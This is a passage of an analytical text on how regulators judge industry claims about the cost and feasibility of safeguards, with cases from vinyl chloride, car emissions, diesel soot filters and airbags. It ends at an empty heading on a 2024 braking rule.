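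The prediction was better than Snell's. Within a year of the rule, a company had begun selling a "stripping" process that improved PVC resin production and reduced workers' exposure to vinyl chloride gas. This probably also helped the firms that made finished products, since vinyl chloride trapped in the resin escapes when they heat it.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *OSHA's 1974 vinyl chloride standard*, a case study prepared for its 1995 report, compared the standard's forecast and actual costs. According to its figures, as reported by Harrington and colleagues, OSHA's technical consultant had forecast a total cost of $1 billion, and the actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. An earlier study from the Wharton School of Business put the cost of the 1 ppm limit at about $20 million a year. OSHA's consultant had forecast about $100 million a year for looser limits,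 which it did consider feasible.

The case is good evidence that an expert forecast can be wrong by a factor of four or five, even when an agency commissions it. It is weaker evidence against the manufacturers' narrower claim about engineering, because the cost figures don't show how many jobs reached 1 ppm without respirators.

### Why forecasts miss

Innovation is the usual explanation for actual costs being lower than forecast. For the sulphur dioxide programme, forecasters assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 percent of the gas, but they typically removed about 95 percent. Forecasters also thought that older boilers could burn a mixture with no more than 5 percent low-sulphur coal, but power companies experimented and reached 40 percent. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way of making HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not damage the ozone layer, but from 1991 most new American cars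 used it in their air conditioners. Sometimes the innovation is simple. US officials once estimated that a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

Agencies have a legal reason to leave such improvements out. OSHA has to show that a limit is feasible and defend its evidence in court, so it tends to base its cost estimates on existing, conventional equipment. The EPA's office for water pollution standards deliberately aims for an upper bound on costs. Firms can use a cheaper method if they find one, so the agency's figure is closer to a maximum than to a best guess.

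Forecast and actual costs are harder to compare when a rule is delayed. Suppose an industry says a rule would be ruinous, the government postpones it for several years, and engineers find a cheap solution in the meantime. The industry's forecast will then look exaggerated, even though, as Harrington and colleagues point out, it might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect at once.

Some forecasts exceed actual costs because firms do not fully comply. A consultant to OSHA predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to meet a 1976 rule on coke oven fumes. They spent $5 million to $7 million, in large part because they had not fully complied.

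Other forecasts are wrong because the government changed the rule after estimating its cost. One study of 12 EPA rules found that officials had made cost-saving changes to all of them during development. Such changes can come days before publication, too late for anyone to revise the estimate. Overestimates are also less likely to be corrected than underestimates, because firms will complain if an agency's figure is far too low, but nobody has much reason to complain about one that is too high. OSHA's forecast for formaldehyde overlooked a cheap substitute that was already on the market. Harrington and colleagues think somebody would have caught a mistake of that kind if it had made the rule look too cheap.

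Forecasters can also expect too much of new technology. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it forecast a total cost of $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use, but these worked so poorly on potatoes that a virus may have cost potato growers alone more than $100 million. The EPA later allowed aldicarb again in some places. In 2010 the agency expected refineries to obtain large volumes of cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but commercial production never reached that scale.

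### Why a firm may overstate its costs

Suppose a regulator requires a factory to remove every ton of pollution that costs less than $100 to remove. The factory can remove its first 1,000 tons for $40 each and the next 1,000 for $80 each. If it reports these costs, the regulator will require both steps, and the factory will spend $40,000 + $80,000 = $120,000. If it persuades the regulator that the second step costs $150 a ton, it will spend only $40,000. The factory saves $80,000 by concealing the $80 method until the rule is final.

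Revealing the method could also hurt the firm later, because under the European system of best available techniques, a method that works in one plant can become the basis for everyone's limits at the next revision. Exaggerating carries little risk, because agencies seldom check afterward. And if regulators expect exaggeration and discount every figure, an honest firm has a reason to inflate its own.

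Firms' incentive to overstate costs depends on how the regulator will use their estimates. The economist E. Kwerel showed in 1977 that the incentive reverses when the regulator charges a fee for each ton of pollution. A regulator who thinks cleanup is cheap will expect a low fee to be enough, so firms gain by understating their costs. If the regulator instead issues a fixed number of tradable permits, firms gain by overstating costs, because the regulator may then issue more permits.

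Forecasts for public works give some support to this reasoning, because the people who make them usually want the project to go ahead. A study of rail projects in eight US cities found that local officials had greatly overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated construction costs. Federal subsidies favoured large rail schemes over buses.

A supplier that sells a safeguard likewise has reason to call it cheap and ready. A leading firm that can comply more easily than its rivals may have the same incentive. DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons, but it also owned patents on several promising substitutes and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to win market share. A regulator should be as wary of such a firm's optimism as of its competitors' pessimism. Statements against a company's interest deserve more weight, which is why Ruckelshaus listened to the parts supplier that warned of production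 problems in 1973.

An inflated estimate does not prove dishonesty. A firm has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting a rule that may never take effect. When a regulator asks for an estimate, the firm's analyst may give the price of equipment already on sale. The firm's engineers look for cheaper methods later, when it has to spend its own money to comply.

### Why frequent overestimates need not show bias

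Simpson objects to the usual reading of these studies. In statistics, forecasts are biased if they are too high or too low on average, so they can be too high most of the time without being biased.

Suppose a rule will cost $50 million with a probability of 80 percent, because engineers find a cheap method, and $300 million with a probability of 20 percent, because they don't. The average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = 100, so an agency that forecasts $100 million has made an unbiased forecast. Yet it will be too high four times in five. The average ratio of forecast to actual cost also looks damning:

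0.8 × (100 ÷ 50) + 0.2 × (100 ÷ 300) ≈ 1.67.

A reader might conclude that the agency exaggerates by two-thirds, when in fact it is right on average.

The ratio of forecast to actual cost misleads even when actual costs are spread symmetrically around the forecast. In Simpson's example, the forecast is 100 and the rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The ratio is 2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, for an average of 1.33. The average is above 1 because a cost below the forecast raises the ratio more than an equally large overrun lowers it.

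Simpson has good reasons to think that the distribution of costs is lopsided. Total cost is a unit cost multiplied by the number of units. In the rare cases when both are unexpectedly large, the product is very large, and those few cases pull the average above the typical outcome. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, about 60 percent of the products are below the average.

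To test for bias, he took 18 rules with usable figures and fitted a line predicting actual cost from the agency's forecast. Unbiased forecasts would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. He found an intercept of −0.092 and a slope of 0.948, with standard errors of 0.132 and 0.084, so the data are consistent with no bias. But the sample was small and unrepresentative, with eight Dutch rules and only one from the EPA. Individual forecasts were often poor, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times that cost.

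His argument is a sound reason not to scale down agency forecasts automatically, but it is a weaker defense of industry's forecasts. If every forecast in Hodges's study had been 100, and 11 of the 12 rules had cost at most 50 each, or 550 together, the twelfth would have had to cost at least 650 for the forecasts to be right on average. No rule in the study cost more than its forecast. But Hodges may have had no chance to find such a rule, because officials may drop or soften a proposal they believe would be ruinously expensive, and nobody can measure the actual cost of a rule that never took effect.

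### The heavy-truck case

Truck dealers cite a case of the opposite error, in which forecast costs were far too low. Between 1997 and 2001 the EPA issued emission rules for heavy trucks, to take effect in stages from the 2004 to the 2010 model years. In *A Look Back at EPA's Cost and Other Impact Projections*, Calpin and Plaza-Jennings (2012) argue on behalf of the American Truck Dealers that the EPA underestimated the costs by a factor of 2 to 5.

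The data come from invoices on which manufacturers listed a surcharge for meeting the rules, and all figures are in 2010 dollars. For the heaviest trucks, the surcharges for 2004 were between $3,674 and $4,762, against an EPA forecast of $922. For 2010 they were between $7,736 and $9,600, against $3,419. For the three makes with data on every stage, the surcharges added up to about $21,500 a truck, roughly four times the EPA's total of $5,136. The comparison of totals is the fairest because the EPA made a single forecast for the 2007 and 2010 limits together, and the comparisons by stage use it twice.

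The dealers had an interest in the result. They submitted the paper as evidence against a later set of vehicle standards, and they used whatever invoices the surveyed dealers had available. Surcharges are also prices, which can differ from manufacturers' costs. A manufacturer might label an unpopular price increase an "EPA surcharge", or offset part of the surcharge with a discount on the rest of the truck. But the EPA's forecast was also meant to represent a price, including mark-ups, and several competing manufacturers charged similar amounts. Many customers rushed to buy trucks before the new limits applied, which suggests that they expected the new models to be more expensive or less reliable.

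The paper also gives a plausible explanation for the error. In 2000 the EPA based its forecast for the strictest limits on NOx adsorbers, which trap nitrogen oxides. Most manufacturers instead chose selective catalytic reduction, which treats the exhaust with an injected fluid. Since they were free to use either, they probably expected adsorbers to be even more expensive or to work less well. The EPA's forecast was probably much too low, but the invoices are not enough to determine the exact factor.

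In another case, the EPA slightly underestimated the cost per car of an emissions inspection programme and greatly overestimated how much pollution it would prevent. Harrington and colleagues also mention that a rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast. They left it out of their 25 rules because it was neither an environmental nor a workplace rule.

### How far to discount an industry figure

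This record does not support applying a fixed discount to industry forecasts, such as halving every one, because the samples are small, researchers chose rules for which they could find data, and the studies of industry's forecasts are the weakest.

Where the law allows a regulator to weigh cost against benefit, the regulator can instead work out how far below the forecast the true cost must be for the rule to be worthwhile. Suppose an industry forecasts a cost of $100 million for a rule with benefits of $70 million. The rule is worthwhile if the true cost is more than 30 percent below the forecast, and past forecasting errors make that quite plausible. If the benefits are only $10 million, the true cost must be less than a tenth of the forecast, and the regulator would need specific evidence to believe that, such as a supplier's quotation.

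A larger discount is reasonable if the forecast is based on the cost of one existing device, while the rule lets firms choose their method and gives them several years to find a better one. But the truck rules also gave manufacturers that choice and plenty of time, and costs still seem to have risen well above the EPA's forecast. A regulator should also check whether its own lower figure depends on industry data, as Snell's partly did.

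The record is a poor basis for dismissing a claim that a safeguard is impossible. These studies measure what firms spent, and a requirement that nobody can meet may look cheap by that measure because firms fail to comply or the government relaxes it. Steelmakers spent very little on their coke ovens partly because they did not fully comply, and the EPA had to revise its renewable fuel quotas when the new kind of ethanol did not become available.

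## Predicting whether technology will arrive in time: car emissions

Once a rule has taken effect, economists can compare its forecast cost with its actual cost. A claim that technology won't be ready in time is harder to check. The government has to decide before the deadline, and if it grants a delay, nobody learns what firms would have achieved without one. The dispute over the 1975 car standards is unusually informative because the EPA made a detailed prediction, a court criticized it in detail, and later events gave some idea of who was right.

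### A deadline with an escape hatch

Before 1970, federal officials could require only what existing technology made feasible, so carmakers could keep the limits loose by developing little new technology. In 1967 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare complained that emission control had tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. Still, the suit was a reason not to treat the industry's failure to produce a safeguard as proof that it was impossible.

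Besides the 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide for 1975 models, the 1970 law required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. The EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year, which Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch", but only on four conditions. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. The firm had to have made all good-faith efforts to comply, and it had to establish that effective technology was not available or had not been available for long enough. Finally, no information before the EPA, including the National Academy of Sciences' study, could indicate that the technology was available.

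The last condition gave the Academy, as an independent assessor, something like a veto over suspensions. As the D.C. Circuit read the law, carmakers could not get a suspension if the Academy found that they had the technology. In January 1972 the Academy found that they did not have it, but under that reading the EPA could still refuse them a suspension.

### How the EPA predicted that the cars would pass

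Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and four American companies followed. The law gave the EPA 60 days from the first application to decide. William Ruckelshaus held three weeks of hearings and refused all five requests on 12 May.

Only one of about 500 cars tested had met the limits, and only if some high readings that the EPA blamed on engine faults were ignored. This seemed to favour the carmakers, but many of the cars lacked the best equipment, and many ran on fuel unlike what drivers would buy in 1975. Ruckelshaus's staff therefore tried to calculate how a properly equipped car would perform.

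They first chose the most promising of five control systems, a converter with a noble-metal catalyst such as platinum, which burns off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust. They then took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, by which point a new engine has settled down, and multiplied them by a deterioration factor to allow for ageing:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

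The staff adjusted both numbers. Lead in petrol coats a catalyst and stops it working. Many companies had tested their cars on lead-free fuel, so the staff raised the figures to allow for the traces of lead they expected in 1975 petrol, about 0.03 grams per gallon. They lowered the figures for cars set up to emit less nitrogen oxide than the 1975 rules required, because this had increased the other two pollutants. They raised the figures again because a prototype may have features that a factory cannot reproduce. Finally, they reduced the deterioration factor because they assumed owners would replace the converter once within 50,000 miles, which the carmakers had not done in their tests.

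The choice of deterioration factor could determine whether a car met the limit. Suppose a car emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA's average factor for Ford's cars was 0.80, which gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, well within the limit of 0.41. The Academy's factor of 2.5 gives 0.75 grams, nearly double the limit.

GM had done little testing of noble-metal catalysts, so the staff instead took the emissions of a GM car with no converter and calculated what would remain if it had one made by the supplier Engelhard. Other companies had tested Engelhard's converters, mostly on Fords.

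By these calculations, one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car would meet the limits. Ruckelshaus concluded that the carmakers had not proved that the technology was unavailable.

### What the court found wrong with the prediction

The American companies appealed, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Harold Leventhal divided the burden of proof. The carmakers had the data, so they had to show that they could not comply, which they did with the test results. If the EPA wanted to rely on a prediction over those results, it had to show that its method was reliable. The court accepted that a regulator could count on technology improving, but not that it could use a "crystal ball" to predict this.

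Leventhal found unexplained assumptions at almost every step. The EPA assumed that Ford's cars would become cleaner with age, but its GM calculation used figures showing that Ford's catalysts removed only 21 to 53 percent of hydrocarbons at 50,000 miles. It discarded bad readings from the Chrysler car because something other than the catalyst had gone wrong, although customers' cars would have such faults too. It allowed 10 percent for the effect of lead on ageing, and nobody could tell where the number came from. It also assumed that drivers would pay for maintenance whose only purpose was to reduce pollution.

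The EPA also had not estimated the margin of error in its prediction. The Academy put the uncertainty in the carmakers' data alone at 20 to 30 percent, and had used 55 cars to recommend an interim standard. The EPA based its prediction on three cars, one of them hypothetical. The court acknowledged that one working light bulb might be enough to prove the principle of electric light, but the EPA did not yet have a working example.

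Some of these faults came from haste. The EPA published its full method more than two months after the decision, so the carmakers couldn't challenge it at the hearings. Chief Judge David Bazelon, who agreed with the result, thought this was the real problem. He wrote that he didn't know enough about deterioration factors to judge whether the EPA's statistics were valid. He would have made the agency expose its method to opposing experts before it decided.

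### Comparing the two possible mistakes

The court also insisted on a reliable method because it thought the EPA would do more harm by wrongly refusing a suspension than by wrongly granting one. An unneeded suspension would leave 1975 cars dirtier than necessary, but the court expected this to do little harm. According to the Academy, 1974 models already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars, so another year at those levels would hardly affect total pollution. A refusal might even make the air worse if the 1975 cars were so expensive or drove so badly that people kept their old ones.

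If the EPA wrongly refused a suspension, carmakers might reach late 1974 with cars they could not legally sell. George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, argued that this was the safer mistake because the EPA could correct it by relaxing the standard if nobody could meet it. If the EPA instead suspended the standard and the technology then turned out to exist, companies would already have relied on the suspension.

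Leventhal answered that relaxing the standard late would punish the company that had done most to comply. He thought this was Ford, which had concentrated on the better catalyst and worked closely with Engelhard. About one American job in seven depended on making cars, so the government would never actually shut down one of the three big companies. If GM missed the standard in 1974, the government would probably loosen it to a level that GM could meet. By then Ford would have prepared its factories to build cleaner cars, which performed worse with the technology of the time. GM would have the more attractive cars, and the court saw no way to compensate Ford. A company that expects the government to loosen a standard for its rivals has a reason not to get ahead of them in meeting it.

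This is a good argument against counting on a late rescue, but events undermined two of the court's premises. By April 1973 the EPA expected a much larger share of GM's sales than of Ford's to meet the limits, so GM now seemed to be ahead. The court had also weighed the harm of a single year's delay and said it was not supporting any further suspensions. The carmakers got more time anyway, and the full limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect five and six years late, respectively.

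### The second decision and the 1975 cars

The court gave Ruckelshaus 60 days to reconsider instead of ordering a suspension, and new hearings produced better evidence. Six GM cars had now run for 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end and two more almost did, even though the cars had started running nearly a year earlier, with less advanced technology. GM's Ernest Starkman, who had warned of a complete stoppage, testified that the company was "on a very steep learning curve".

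Ruckelshaus's staff also corrected their method. They showed the carmakers a draft and dropped or changed many of the features the companies disputed. They assessed each family of engines instead of relying on the best single car. They ran a quarter of a million calculations to allow for chance differences between cars and between tests, and reported only results in which they had 95 percent confidence. By that standard, cars representing at least 66 percent of the industry's sales would pass. Ruckelshaus thought enough models would probably pass to meet basic demand, but he saw a significant risk that they would not.

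In April he suspended the standards so that factories would not have to fit converters to every car in the same year. His ruling, in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), set interim limits that would force carmakers to use converters in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Most models sold elsewhere could pass without them. The companies would learn to mass-produce converters without risking their whole output.

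| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars, for comparison | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 models, national | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 models, national interim | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 models, California interim | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original target (1975, or 1976 for nitrogen oxides) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| First national models subject to the original target | 1980 | 1981 | 1994 |

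Carmakers then went much further than required. About 85 percent of 1975 models had catalysts, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a study for California's air agency. Carmakers chose catalysts because the oil embargo had made buyers want economical cars, and the other devices that could meet the interim limits used more fuel.

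Honda's solution was different. Its CVCC engine ignites a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which sets fire to a much leaner mixture in the cylinder, so that less pollution forms in the first place. Every Honda that the EPA tested easily met the original 1975 limits. Honda also modified a Chevrolet Vega, a small GM car, which met the limits and used less fuel than before. Honda reported success with a full-sized Chevrolet too, though the EPA had not verified this.

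The engine showed that known technology could meet the 1975 limits, at least in small cars, but not that Detroit could meet them on time. Ford said it could not introduce such engines widely before 1978 and would need a decade to change over completely. Ruckelshaus agreed that the other manufacturers would need considerably more than five years to modify their equipment. Ford had an interest in giving long estimates, but two makers of machine tools, who would have profited from a changeover, thought the industry would need 12 years to convert to a completely new type of engine.

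### Forecast costs and later delays

In March 1973 Chrysler published a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* warning that federal limits could add as much as $1,300 to the cost of buying and running a car for five years. It based the figure on an estimate by scientists advising Congress, but that estimate was for the stricter 1976 limits and an expensive system with two catalysts. The Academy forecast that the emission equipment on a 1975 car with a single catalyst would cost about $160 more than on a 1973 model. Chen and colleagues cite two later estimates that the converters saved motorists between $65 and $310 on 1975 cars, once lower running costs are included.

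For emission controls more generally, the EPA later compared cost forecasts with actual costs and found that its own forecasts were within 20 percent. Manufacturers' forecasts ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. The EPA was evaluating its own forecasts, but some wider studies of industry forecasts show a similar pattern.

By March 1975, carmakers had obtained two postponements and wanted a five-year freeze, according to the *Science* article that Muskie reprinted. Congress amended the law in 1977 to delay the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and to loosen the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0. The EPA still waived the carbon monoxide limit for about a third of 1981 and 1982 petrol cars.

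In 1973 researchers found that converters also turned sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid, which came out of the exhaust pipe. This side effect had received little attention in the 1972 dispute. For a while some people feared that converters would do more harm than good. By 1975 an EPA researcher thought this risk had been exaggerated, though he conceded that the data were ambiguous.

### Which of the industry's claims were right

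GM was wrong in 1973 to say that putting catalysts in its 1975 models was out of the question. The industry's fears about durability were also exaggerated. Chrysler reported that up to 40 percent of its catalysts had failed in tests, but many of these had physical damage that made little difference to the exhaust. Some partly melted catalysts still removed more than 70 percent of the hydrocarbons and 90 percent of the carbon monoxide.

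Ruckelshaus had accepted the warning of chaos in the factories, yet carmakers fitted converters to most of their cars in the first year without the stoppage that Starkman had thought possible. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the danger was smaller than it seemed, because imperfect converters could more easily meet the looser interim limits, and companies could leave converters off any model that caused trouble.

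The carmakers have a better case on the full limits. Even with its revised method, the EPA could not show with confidence that more than two-thirds of 1975 sales would comply, and the tests of GM's cars left little margin. But the long delay after 1975 does not prove that the limits were infeasible throughout, since California applied the original hydrocarbon limit to 1977 models, three years before the rest of the country.

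The EPA could not confidently predict that any of Chrysler's models would pass, but this was partly Chrysler's own doing. The company had spent only a sixth to a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much relative to sales. Ruckelshaus wrote that he was "seriously troubled" by this. He acknowledged that a smaller company may find it harder to pay for research, but Chrysler's results were poor evidence of what a determined manufacturer could do.

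The industry was largely right about the date for nitrogen oxides. In 1975 the only device that seemed capable of reaching 0.4 grams was the dual catalyst, which used extra fuel. The eventual solution was the three-way catalyst, which removes all three pollutants but works properly only if the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel. Engineers added an oxygen sensor and electronic controls to hold that ratio. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, notes that nobody in the 1970s foresaw that emission and safety rules would lead to the computerised car. Both sides were therefore making predictions without knowing about the technology that would matter most.

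### A filter that lasted 12,800 miles

In 1980 the EPA made a prediction based on even less test evidence, and this time the court upheld it. Diesel cars emitted 30 to 70 times as much soot as petrol cars. The EPA limited their soot to 0.60 grams per mile from the 1982 model year and 0.20 grams from 1985. Existing models emitted from 0.23 grams for the Volkswagen Rabbit to 0.84 for a large Oldsmobile. The EPA expected most of the reduction to come from the trap-oxidizer, an exhaust filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off, so the owner doesn't have to clean or replace the filter.

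Nobody had made a soot filter that lasted long enough. In the best test, a metal-mesh filter lasted 12,800 miles on a GM Opel, whose drivers avoided hills, hard acceleration and speeds above 45 miles per hour. At the end it was catching about 55 percent of the soot, roughly as much as when it was new. The law required emission controls to work for 50,000 miles, and the EPA thought the filter material should last 100,000. GM argued that nobody could predict when a filter would succeed without further experiments, so any standard that relied on one was premature.

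The D.C. Circuit decided the case as *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), named after an environmental group that had sued because it thought the limits were too weak. Judge Abner Mikva wrote for the majority that an agency relying on technology that firms have yet to perfect must answer any theoretical objections to it, identify the major steps that remain, and give plausible reasons for believing that the industry can complete each step in time. The agency does not have to solve the engineering problems itself or disprove every suggestion that something unforeseen might go wrong.

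GM did not dispute the theory. It had called trap-oxidizers the most promising kind of filter and had told the EPA that they might be ready for 1985 models. It also agreed with the EPA that engineers still needed a durable and efficient filter material, a way of igniting the soot, and a control that would start the burning automatically.

The evidence on ignition and control was fairly good. Restricting the air supply to the engine makes the exhaust hot enough to burn soot, and GM had done this successfully at speeds above 35 miles per hour. Its test car already used a microprocessor to control the process. The EPA had burned a hole through a filter in one of its tests, but the court did not think this proved that proper control was infeasible.

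The evidence on durability was much thinner. The EPA pointed out that many materials had worked well when new, and that filters had improved markedly in 18 months. It had few durability results because researchers had been reluctant to pay for long tests before they solved more basic problems. Mikva found these reasons plausible and noted that the industry's own forecasts supported them. But the reasons showed only that research was going well, and did not explain how a filter would last four times as long in harder driving. Judge Roger Robb accepted the majority's test but dissented on this point. GM had been studying soot control since 1974 and had tried materials from at least 16 manufacturers, and Robb thought the EPA was offering "pious hope and speculation".

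A shortfall in efficiency would have been easier to deal with than a filter that wore out after 12,800 miles, which no small adjustment could fix. If a car at the 1982 limit of 0.60 grams had a filter that caught 55 percent of the soot, it would emit 0.27 grams. To reach 0.20 grams, the filter would have to catch two-thirds of the soot. The EPA could cover that gap by loosening the limit a little.

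Mikva had two main reasons for being more lenient than the court had been in 1973. First, the EPA's earlier prediction had reinterpreted existing test results that counted against it, so judges could reasonably expect the agency to defend its statistics, but engineers have no comparable method for calculating when they will solve a design problem. Second, the carmakers had four to five years, about half for development and half for preparing production, so the EPA could relax the limit before any company had committed its factories. A mistake was therefore less likely to punish a leader as it might have punished Ford.

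### What became of the filter

In early 1984 the EPA postponed the 0.20 limit from the 1985 models to the 1987 models because filter development had been slower than the agency had predicted. Mercedes-Benz put ceramic filters on diesel cars for California from the 1985 model year, but the filters proved unreliable and the company dropped them within a few years. By the time the limit took effect, few Americans were buying diesel cars, and carmakers met it mostly with cleaner engines.

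Peugeot introduced the first successful mass-produced filter for diesel cars in 2000. Filters became standard on new diesel trucks in the United States from 2007 and on new diesel cars in Europe around 2010. They relied heavily on electronic fuel injection, which can heat the exhaust when needed but was much cruder in 1980. The EPA was right that the remaining problems were matters of engineering, but its date for a durable filter on ordinary cars was about 15 years too early. GM had correctly argued that nobody could yet predict when such a filter would be ready.

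The court may still have applied its test correctly. Mikva wrote that it was not the judges' task to decide whether the agency was correct, and an agency can have plausible reasons for every step of a forecast that will probably fail. If three independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of success by the deadline, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

The 1972 forecast was more accurate than the 1980 forecast, even though only the later one held up in court. Test results were a better guide than either ruling to whether the technology would arrive in time. Within a year of the 1972 forecast, GM had cars that met the limits after the full 50,000 miles, whereas the best soot filter in 1980 had covered about a quarter of that distance in gentle driving.

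## Car safety: airbags, automatic braking and alcohol detection

GM's test cars of 1973 and the soot filter of 1980 were demonstrations, meaning working products or tests that show firms can meet all or part of a requirement. A demonstration can refute the claim that nobody knows how to build a safeguard, but it doesn't show that every firm can build one that works every time and sells at a price buyers will pay. This difference has been central to disputes over airbags, automatic braking and alcohol detection.

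Airbags, automatic braking and alcohol detection all fall under a 1966 law that lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, set standards for new vehicles. A standard must be "practicable", meet the need for safety and use objective terms. "Practicable" covers cost as well as technology. In a 1972 ruling on airbags, a federal appeals court held that NHTSA could issue technology-forcing standards. NHTSA (2024) went further in its reply to carmakers who had petitioned against its braking rule, arguing that a standard can be practicable even if no single current vehicle meets all of it.

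### Airbags and the cost of small numbers

US officials first proposed requiring airbags in 1969, when few Americans wore seat belts. The requirement became a performance standard for "passive restraints", meaning devices that protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers objected mainly to the cost. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) recounts that they also worried about reliability. A driver can feel brakes wearing out, but an airbag may sit unused for years before it has to inflate within milliseconds. Carmakers feared lawsuits over bags that failed to inflate, inflated for no reason, or injured people in moderate collisions.

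GM tested some of these fears when it offered airbags on certain Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs in the 1974 to 1976 model years. It had prepared to build more than 100,000 such cars and hoped to sell 300,000, but it sold little more than 10,000. The bags performed well enough for Abeles to call the fleet a successful field test, so GM had shown that it could build a working airbag and sell it to the public.

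The fleet was too small to show whether the airbags were reliable. A fault that affects one car in 100,000 would probably never have appeared in it, but would affect 100 of every 10 million cars sold. The poor sales were also hard to interpret. Dealers blamed the price of $225 to $315. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, argued that the company's usual way of calculating costs would have led to a price of about $100. GM had also done little to market the option.

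The price of an airbag depended heavily on how many a company made. In 1982 the Automobile Occupant Protection Association published estimates for production runs of different sizes:

| Airbags produced | Estimated price to the buyer, 1982 dollars |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 500 |
| 500,000 | 280 |
| 1,000,000 | 240 |
| 2,000,000 | 185 |

GM's own estimates also depended on production volume. It expected a price of $581 if it made 400,000 airbags, but $193 if it put them in nearly all its cars. A carmaker and a regulator could therefore publish very different figures by assuming different volumes, without either misjudging the engineering.

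The number of airbags carmakers would produce depended in turn on the rule. As long as they could comply with cheaper automatic seat belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes, they could expect to sell few airbags. Low expected sales made each airbag expensive, and the expense was then a reason not to require them. An airbag-only rule would have made airbags cheaper by guaranteeing large production runs.

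Production volume did not explain the whole gap. According to an internal government memo of 1979, which a consumer group released to the press, GM expected each airbag in a run of 400,000 to cost the company $221. GM's $581 price was 2.6 times that. NHTSA normally assumed that buyers would pay about twice the manufacturer's cost, which would have meant a price of about $440. Abeles concludes that the industry sometimes inflated its forecasts on purpose, by assuming small volumes and spreading its investment over an unusual period.

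### The State Farm decision

In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to start fitting passive restraints in their 1982 models. NHTSA cancelled the order in 1981, under a new administration. It reasoned that the rule might save few lives because carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach and leave unused. The insurer State Farm was among those who sued.

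In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. If detachable belts were a poor way to comply, the obvious response was to consider banning them. The Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost", since airbags had by then proved effective.

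The ruling limits what a regulator may infer from an industry's conduct. Carmakers' choice of an inferior device was not evidence that the better one was infeasible. However, the Court did not order NHTSA to require airbags or decide what they would cost.

Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued a new rule in 1984. It covered 10 percent of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models, but still allowed automatic belts instead of airbags. She thought airbags were less cost-effective and feared that the public would turn against an unfamiliar device. But drivers disliked the automatic belts. Chrysler and Ford moved quickly to airbags, and Detroit's sales of cars with airbags rose from just over 400,000 in 1989 to nearly two million in 1990. In 1991, Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later.

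### What airbags cost and whom they harmed

Ford's first airbags of the 1980s show that a company's truthful report of its costs can be a poor guide to future costs. Ford sold airbags on its small Tempo for as much as $815 and reportedly lost money on them. Engineers working for NHTSA took a Tempo's system apart and priced its components. They estimated that each system cost $815 in a production run of 25,000 and $258 in a run of 350,000.

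By 2000, similar studies put the price of front airbags in three ordinary models at $370 to $389 in 2002 dollars. From 1976 to 1982, carmakers' estimates had averaged $1,032, and those of the government, insurers and others had averaged $474, also in 2002 dollars. These averages combine different designs and production volumes, so the exact ratios mean little. But the industry's figures were clearly less accurate, though some of the government's early estimates, at $258 to $332, were probably too low.

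NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives by August 2003. They had also killed people in low-speed crashes, mostly children, infants and small women. Early airbags inflated with a fixed force, and NHTSA later acknowledged that inflating them fast enough to pass the original standard was inherently dangerous. Later designs adjust the force.

Opponents of airbags could fairly cite these deaths. One of the industry's early fears was that airbags would injure people in moderate collisions. This had happened, and the government's own test had contributed to it. The deaths did not make the claims about cost more accurate, but they showed that a safeguard can pass its official test and still be dangerous in circumstances the test leaves out. GM's fleet of 10,000 cars could provide little evidence of this danger because so few of them would have had a low-speed crash with a child in the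 front seat.

### The 2024 braking rule

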